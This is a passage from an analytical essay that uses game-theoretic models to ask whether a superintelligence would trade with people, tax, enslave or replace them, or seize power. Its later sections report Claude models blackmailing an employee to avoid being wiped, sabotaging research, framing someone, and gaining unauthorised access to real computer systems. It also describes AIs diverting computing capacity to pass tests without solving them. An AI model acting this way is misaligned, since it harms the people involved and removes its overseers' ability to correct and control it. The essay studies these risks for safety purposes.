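The right side is what the AI gains now by stealing instead of skimming. The left side rises with the AI's patience and with the amount of production that would leave.

People's threat to leave for a rival is credible only if the rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. If it wants zinc just as much, it will take less only if it too fears losing people to someone else. Several AIs competing for people might restrain one another, but they could also agree to send people back, as American states did with runaway slaves. People would have to leave their mines and farmland behind, so an AI that could work the mines itself would lose little when they left.

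### A patient ruler without rivals

In the third situation, people cannot leave. Thompson applies Olson's idea of the stationary bandit to an AI that taxes people so that they keep producing zinc. The condition is the same as before, except that T is now the tax and s is what the AI can steal from people who have stopped producing a surplus.

Suppose that S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. If the AI steals rather than taxes, it gains 70 now but loses 25 in every later period. Taxing is the better choice if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

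But a long life doesn't guarantee patience if the AI might lose power. Suppose the AI cares equally about every period but has a 30 percent chance of losing control to another AI in each one. Its discount factor is then 0.7, which is low enough that it steals.

Some researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term goals, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson also warns AI developers that this could backfire, since a powerful AI that ignores the future would rather steal than tax. He and the researchers may both be right, because short-term goals could make an AI less likely to become all-powerful but more dangerous if it did.

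In the second and third situations, the AI never trades. Thompson gets this result by assuming that buying zinc earns the AI less than taxing, and also less than robbing people who have stopped producing a surplus. In the example, buying would have to earn it less than 5. If it could buy all the zinc for 40, it would earn 60 in every period and prefer buying to taxing. The difference between buying and taxing may not matter much to the people involved, because they can't refuse either a ruler that sets the price of zinc or one that takes the zinc but leaves them enough to keep working.

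Thompson says that the same argument applies to enslavement. An AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them in the long run, and he thinks this interest in their output would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. But it would protect them only from cruelty that reduced their output, and the same interest did not stop slave owners from using the whip.

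He also suggests that the AI might limit its own powers. Some rulers accepted limits on what they could take so that their subjects would invest more. An AI might likewise commit to a fixed tax, and it would gain if people's extra output was worth more to it than the freedom it gave up. Olson's difficulty remains, because no judge above the AI could enforce its promise.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, the AI can deal with people only once, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no stake in what people produce later. People can still protect themselves as Leeson's villagers did, by producing only what they need until someone pays them in advance.

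Let E be what the AI gains from a completed purchase, and I what it gains by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. Robbing people who have almost nothing gives it s, which is less than I. The zinc arrives only after people have had time to produce it, so the purchase is worth δE today. The AI will pay in advance if δE is at least I, or:

δ ≥ I/E

If E is 60 and I is 15, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough. Thompson concludes from this case that cooperation with a superintelligence doesn't require shared goals, equal strength, repeated dealings or anyone to enforce agreements.

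However, his explanation of why people would keep the bargain weakens this conclusion. He says they would deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take whatever they have. The AI must therefore still be there when the zinc is due, and if it can wait to collect the zinc, it may also be able to stay and force people to work.

Let F be what the AI gains from forced work after paying for guards and food. It pays in advance only if E is at least as large as F. Suppose the zinc is worth 90 and the AI would have to pay 30 for it, so E is 60:

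| Kind of work | Value of what forced workers produce | Cost of guarding and feeding them | Gain from force (F) | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that mainly takes effort | 80 | 15 | 65 | Force |
| Work that force spoils | 40 | 15 | 25 | Payment in advance |

The forest hid Leeson's rubber gatherers from supervision, but a superintelligence might be able to watch every worker constantly at little cost. It would then spend less on guards and detect careless work more easily, so fewer kinds of work would belong in the second row.

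People also can't hide everything an AI might want. Thompson assumes that robbing people who live at subsistence isn't worth the AI's time, which seems reasonable if they have only a little zinc. But they would still occupy land and use energy. If the AI wants those, s could easily exceed I, and producing less would not protect anyone.

### What if machines can do the work?

All three situations without punishment depend on the assumption that what people produce stays worth having. This assumption needs testing most, because a superintelligence could presumably design machines to do the same work.

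Suppose that the AI in the third situation can also replace people. It seizes their stock of 100, pays a one-time cost of 200 to remove them and install machines, and earns 40 in every later period. Replacement is then worth −100 + 40δ/(1 − δ). It is better than taxing if:

−100 + 40δ/(1 − δ) > 30/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 140δ > 130, so δ must be above about 0.93.

| What the AI does | Value if δ is 0.5 | Value if δ is 0.8 | Value if δ is 0.9 | Value if δ is 0.95 | Value if δ is 0.99 |
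|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals everything | 105 | 120 | 145 | 195 | 595 |
| Taxes people | 60 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Replaces people | −60 | 60 | 260 | 660 | 3,860 |

The armed trader who could replace a village faced the same choice, but the result is more troubling here because Thompson relies on the AI being very patient. With these figures, people are safe from both theft and replacement only if δ is between 0.74 and 0.93. If the AI cares equally about every period, people are safe only if it has about a 7 to 26 percent chance of losing power in each one, and it would replace them if it had no chance of losing power.

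If replacing people cost more, the AI would have to be more patient before it did so, but a patient enough AI would still replace them. With a one-time cost of 1,000 instead of 200, it would replace people once δ passed about 0.99. As with the village, people are safe at every level of patience only if the machines would earn the AI no more than the tax does.

The machines don't have to produce as much as people do. Suppose people produce 100 in each period and pay 30 of it in tax. Machines that produce only 40 would still be worth more to the AI, because it keeps all 40. The earlier comparison between kR and the value of seizing resources overstated what the AI gains from people, since it counted everything they made as a possible gain for the AI. If the AI could force people to hand over 50, it would get more from them than from the machines, so harsher exploitation might keep them alive.

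If the machines' yield grows over time, even a less patient AI would replace people. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modelled conflict over time and found that it wastes more when the parties' resources could grow faster. Growth has a similar effect here, although their model is not about replacement. If the machines' yield rises by 5 percent each period while the tax stays at 30, the AI replaces people once δ passes about 0.84 instead of 0.93.

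### Will human work keep its value?

The future value of human work determines whether the tax or the machines would earn more. Thompson relies on comparative advantage here, but that argument weakens as computing power becomes more plentiful.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy where AI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He calls work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, "bottleneck" work. Because the number of people is fixed, they can't keep up with a growing economy, so computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do some of it, along with work the economy could grow without, such as crafts and hospitality.

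People would still earn wages in this economy, because their work saves computing power. But nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that could do the same job. Workers' share of income would therefore shrink towards zero. Restrepo assumes a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

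Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone. He concedes that this argument fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and people own these resources too.

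That last point assumes that people can keep what they own. A superintelligence that nobody can punish could take the land or refuse to allow the zone. We can estimate from Restrepo's wages what human work would be worth to such an AI, but not whether the AI would pay them. He observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his future economy "we would not be missed". Thompson's argument requires that the AI be noticeably worse off without us.

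Physical work may keep its value for longer than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that reasoning tasks need 10^11 to 10^13 computing operations a second, while dexterous robots need 10^15 to 10^18. On these figures, people could go on doing physical work long after computers had taken over office work. But this advantage lasts indefinitely only if computing power stops growing or some tasks are impossible to automate. Otherwise Restrepo's result still holds eventually, because his model already allows some tasks to need far more computing than others.

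In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling share of income going to workers accounted for 16 percent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. This is evidence that automation can reduce workers' share of income and still leave them better off. But those workers could change jobs, unlike the coerced workers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, whom higher productivity made worse off.

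The effect on wages also depends on which tasks machines take over. *What will be scarce?*, an essay by Alex Imas, gives two examples from the work of David Autor and Neil Thompson (a different Thompson). Accounting software did the simpler parts of bookkeeping, which left more specialised work and raised wages. Inventory systems did the harder parts of warehouse work, which made the jobs easier to get and lowered wages. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson 2026) also considers a future in which machines do expert work better and more cheaply, so that human expertise has no economic value. Autor and Thompson think the main challenge would then be to keep democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely.

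In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of work with measurable results to fall to zero and human verification of that work to become scarce. Verification is valuable to people who want to know whether an AI has done what they asked. An AI that was no longer accountable to people would have little reason to pay for it.

While human labour is still useful, it might restrain AIs less directly. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models AIs that divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Each AI values both the firm's profit and its own score on the task. When AIs divert capacity to the task, firms have less use for workers, so wages fall. Lower wages then make useful AI work more profitable, which gives the AIs a reason to divert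 less.

The model also contains an opposite effect. Diversion raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's income but leave the AIs' scores untouched. As that risk grows, useful work becomes less attractive to the AIs, and they divert more. The same economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a low level, but these are only guesses. More importantly, the restraint depends on the AIs valuing profit and on firms needing workers as well as AI. Thompson's AI does not care about any firm's profit, and if machines replaced the workers, there would be no wages to fall.

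### Paying an AI that needs nothing

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own. It would have little reason to rob them, but its factories might poison their air. Using Coase's reasoning about bargains, he argues that people could pay the AI to pollute less if the agreement were cheap to define and enforce. He adds that greater harm would give people more reason to find a way to pay.

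People may be willing to pay an AI to clean up pollution but have nothing it wants. Suppose the pollution does 500 worth of harm to people, and cleaning it up would cost the AI 20. Both sides would gain from any payment between these amounts. But if the AI wants nothing from people, they can't offer it anything it values at 20.

If people do own something the AI wants, the AI may prefer to take it by force. Suppose they offer materials worth 60 to the AI if it cleans up its pollution, which would cost it 20, but it could seize the materials at a cost of 10. Accepting the offer would earn it 40, while seizing the materials and continuing to pollute would earn it 50. When the AI can seize the payment, a bribe succeeds only if cleaning up costs less than seizure. People could do better by offering something that force would spoil, such as honest advice, if the AI had any use for it.

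Paying could also encourage threats. An AI that knew people would pay for cleaner air could start polluting to be paid to stop, like the man in Baldwin's example who tips the boat so that he can offer to stop.

### An AI that cannot control its own agents

An AI might also choose to stay weak. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. If the strongest party is an AI that always wants more paperclips, it ends up with all the resources. But Gans assumes that a newly activated AI has no power and must find a way to acquire it.

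Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want something different, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources as well as everyone else's. A paperclip AI that foresees this will never switch the specialist on. It can safely use research AIs, which have no power to take anything, and it will get all its resources through trade. He concludes that people would be no worse off than if the AI did not exist.

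The paperclip AI might try to solve the problem by programming the specialist to hand over whatever it seized and then switch itself off. Gans doubts that this would work, because the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep accumulating power.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) admits that his result depends on two contestable assumptions. The first is that improvement requires creating a separate AI. If an AI could become more powerful and still keep its original goals, it would have no reason to avoid improving itself. The second is that an AI could not align its successors with itself.

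Salib makes a broader argument that needs neither assumption. An improved AI could threaten the original whether it is a separate system or an altered version of the same one. Giving the improved AI the same kind of goal may not remove the threat. If a paperclip AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, a stronger copy with the same kind of goal will compete with it for steel. Salib therefore expects an AI to avoid improving itself if it can recognise this danger but can't yet align a stronger AI. He predicts that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

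This argument is reasonable for an AI that is still fairly weak, but that AI holds back because it fears its successors, not because it needs people. The restraint would end once the AI learned to build successors that shared its goals. Thompson starts from that point by assuming that his AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates.

Salib recognises that people could also build the stronger AI themselves. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would have little reason to preserve anyone's future output. If it were already strong enough to steal, it would be in the position of the insecure ruler with a discount factor of 0.7.

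## What could keep force ruled out between people and a superintelligence?

Blau gave three reasons why a party may be unable to take what it needs by force: it is too weak, norms effectively prohibit it, or the benefit loses its value when it is forced. A superintelligence would probably not be too weak, and machines could do much of the work that people do badly when forced. That leaves norms, which can be external, like an enforced law, or internal, when a party refuses to use force even though nobody could stop it.

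### Why both sides might attack

The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a detailed case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that law could keep force ruled out. They are mainly concerned with AIs of "moderate power", which might escape human control but could lose a war with people. Under present law, such an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police would side with the company. The AI therefore has reason to resist. Neither side would gain much from a limited attack, because the other could regroup and strike back, so Salib and Goldstein treat every attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently.

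They chose these payoffs to illustrate the problem:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

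Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Promising never to delete it might help: people could still make the AI work for them, but they would treat it less harshly. In one version of the game, the payoffs are then 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AI. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would get them 3,000.

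But this result depends on the numbers chosen. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will keep the arrangement only if they get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise would work. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that people could gain by breaking.

### Many small contracts

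Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to hear the case. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing power.

Without a court, a buyer and a seller face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A court can make the cheat pay damages, so that each gets 2 if only one cheats. Both sides then do best by keeping the bargain.

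The AI needs the other two rights because a contract does little for someone whose earnings anyone can confiscate. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants and took all their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover their loans once the Inquisition had imprisoned a debtor.

Each side gains only 3 from a trade and could gain 5,000 by attacking, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and can attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade becomes more profitable for both.

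They ignore discounting in this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only for a very patient party. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ). This is more than 5,000 only if:

δ > 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994

If δ is lower, no number of trades is enough. An AI that traded once a day would meet this condition if it valued next year's gains at a little over 80 percent of this year's, but one that traded once a month would have to value them at more than 99 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the condition might be easy to meet while people still have plenty to sell.

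Fixing the payoff for attacking at 5,000 is a bigger problem. If the winner could use the captured resources to earn at least 3 in the time that one trade takes, the total gains from trading would never overtake those from attacking. As with Thompson's patient AI, a long future would then favour replacement.

### Each side has to trust the other

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, the two sides may still fight. Each wants to trade only if the other won't attack, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Let V be the total value of trade to each side, and p the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Trading is worth pV, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore at least as good if:

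p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000)

| Trades each side expects | Value of trade (V) | How likely the other side must be to stay peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 5,100 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

Peace can last despite a lot of distrust when trade is much better than attacking, but if trade is only slightly better, a 10 percent suspicion is enough to start a war.

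Salib and Goldstein think people could build trust by granting these rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People could still make AIs work for nothing then, so paying them would be costly and would show that people meant to keep their promises. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports their argument about moderately powerful AIs, but in both cases neither side was far beyond the other's power to harm.

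### Who would enforce the law?

The main objection to relying on law is that it binds only those it can be enforced against. Salib and Goldstein accept this for AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. They write "We are dead either way" about the case where the first AIs people consider giving rights to are that strong.

A superintelligence that could win any war with few losses would get a payoff of nearly 5,000 even if people fought back, so it wouldn't need to trust or fear them. It would also gain less from each trade as machines became better at what people do. If its gain per trade fell from 3 to 0.03, it would need 166,667 trades to earn more than 5,000. And if nobody could make it pay damages, a contract for a vaccine would be as unenforceable as a promise not to attack.

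Salib and Goldstein also consider the view that states obey international law only when it suits them. They answer that AI companies, judges and police officers already live under domestic law and mostly follow it. This is a good reason to expect people to keep their promises to an AI, but it doesn't explain why an AI that no court could control would keep its own.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want to prevent AIs from becoming that strong. AIs with rights would also have duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so a fine can deter it. They would base the fine on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private.

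People could also make an AI lose more from a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. Like the empty stores in Angola, it would leave a robber less to take. But the villagers only had to leave their rubber in the forest, whereas people would have to keep the system working while an AI tried to disable it.

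Granting an AI rights could backfire if it used its earnings to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would at worst delay a war that was otherwise practically certain. This follows from the payoffs in their model, but they acknowledge that the starting position may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If people could have shut an AI down safely, giving it property and a right to sue might make a manageable problem unmanageable.

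### Would AIs need the same law themselves?

In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson gave a different reason why law might protect people. He thought that people should care less about what robots want than about whether robots and people accept the same law. If robots can get what they want only by trading for it, their goals don't matter much. He compared people in a future with vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want a country where their savings will be safe. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, he argued, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

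In this argument, the AIs would enforce the law to protect themselves from one another, and people would benefit because the law also covered them. People wouldn't need to be useful or able to enforce anything.

People's small share of the wealth might protect them. Suppose they own 1 percent of everything and many equally strong AIs share the rest. If the AIs confiscated people's property and divided it equally, each would become about 1 percent richer. An AI that wanted as much wealth as possible would refuse to join in if confiscation carried more than a 1 percent risk of a war in which it lost everything. If people's share fell to 0.1 percent, a risk of 0.1 percent would deter it.

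Confiscating human property could pose almost no risk to AIs' own property if AIs protected only one another's, as slaveholders did. Hanson's argument is stronger if so many contracts between AIs involve human property that confiscating it would cause chaos.

It also requires many AIs with different interests. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, partly because millions of copies with identical goals might coordinate perfectly. Such copies would have no disputes for a law to settle, and a superintelligence that had defeated its rivals wouldn't need a law either.

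### Agents that could farm, trade or rob

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to study whether artificial agents would create an order among themselves. Its simulated world had nine agents, each of which started with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Every day, the agents could farm, trade with one another or rob one another. They differed in aggressiveness, greed and strength, and strength affected their chances of winning a fight. Each agent remembered the last 30 actions that involved it.

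At first, the agents often robbed each other. Later they formed alliances and gave up some of their freedom in return for protection, until they all accepted the authority of a single agent and traded peacefully. Dai and colleagues compared this with Hobbes's account of how people leave the state of nature.

The design made this outcome more likely. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they wanted peace and stability for the sake of long-term survival. The language model's training data probably also included a good deal about Hobbes and social contracts. And the researchers kept the differences in strength small so that one agent would not dominate the others too early and cut the simulation short.

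The simulation is some evidence that agents of similar strength can establish an order, as Hobbes expected of people, so it slightly supports Hanson's assumption that AIs would have a law. But it can't show whether they would extend that law to much weaker outsiders, which is the question that matters most here, because the simulation included none. The results also depended on settings such as how much the agents could remember, and the simulation used models from 2024, which were much less capable than today's.

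### Training an AI to hold back

If nobody can enforce a law against a superintelligence, it will obey only if it is disposed to. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AIs to be motivated to follow the law. Such restraint would not depend on courts or on what people could offer the AI in return. It would resemble the shared values that Parsons thought most people learn as children, except that developers would have to instil them in the AI.

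There is some evidence about how well this works in present models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models made a threat like the robber's, saying they would expose the affair unless he called off the plan.

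Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
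|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas | 15% |
| A similar amount, with ethical reasons | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens, with ethical reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users with dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the model had not practised anything much like the tests. In its training examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, a document that describes how it should behave.

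In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. In similar experiments, the improvement survived later training. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases.

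Training can give a model some restraint that carries over to situations it has not practised, but it often fails to. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a different name, as if some of its restraint were tied to the character called Claude.

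### Knowing a rule and following it

Events outside the fictional tests also give reason for caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and an outside contractor's mistake had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had already described both faults in reports on earlier models.

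A model may also recognise that an action is questionable and take it anyway. Kutasov and colleagues quote typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail in the fictional test. The model, whose goal was to serve American interests, noted that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail. It called this an "ethical gray area" but decided to act, because it couldn't serve those interests once it had been wiped.

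Blau's condition was that norms *effectively* prohibit force. A model that recognises blackmail and still uses it to protect its goal knows the norm but isn't effectively bound by it. A good test result doesn't prove that a norm is effective either. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in it, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

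A model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful for checking whether a norm binds it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to monitor the models' internal workings directly. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned but that he was very worried about future ones.

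### How much restraint would be enough?

A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring when a single failure could be permanent. Suppose an AI uses force in 1 percent of the situations where it could gain by doing so. If the situations are independent, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 of them without using force. Even if an AI behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble the situations the AI will face later.

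An AI's restraint may not be enough if the AI can weigh it against other goals. In the earlier example, a legal penalty of 60 was enough to stop the expert from seizing the client's materials. An AI might treat its own rule against force as a cost of 60 too. That rule would prevent the seizure, but it wouldn't stop the AI from replacing the client with machinery that would produce materials worth 400 in the client's workshop. After paying 20 to remove the client and install the machinery, and counting 60 for breaking the rule, the AI would gain 320, compared with 100 from trading. Since a superintelligence might gain an enormous amount by taking people's resources, it may need to refuse to consider force at all, or care about people enough that taking their resources would not seem like a gain.

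The rule would also have to require the right things. An AI trained only to obey the law would have returned runaway slaves to their owners where the law required it. Such an AI also might not need to break a law if it could lawfully change it. People would need an AI that cared about the rule's purpose, which is roughly what Kutasov and colleagues tried to teach by giving reasons.

People could control every model in these experiments, so when one behaved badly, researchers could study the failure, change the training and try again. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem, and they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. If nobody could overpower a superintelligence, its restraint would have to work the first time, because people could retrain it afterwards only if it let them.
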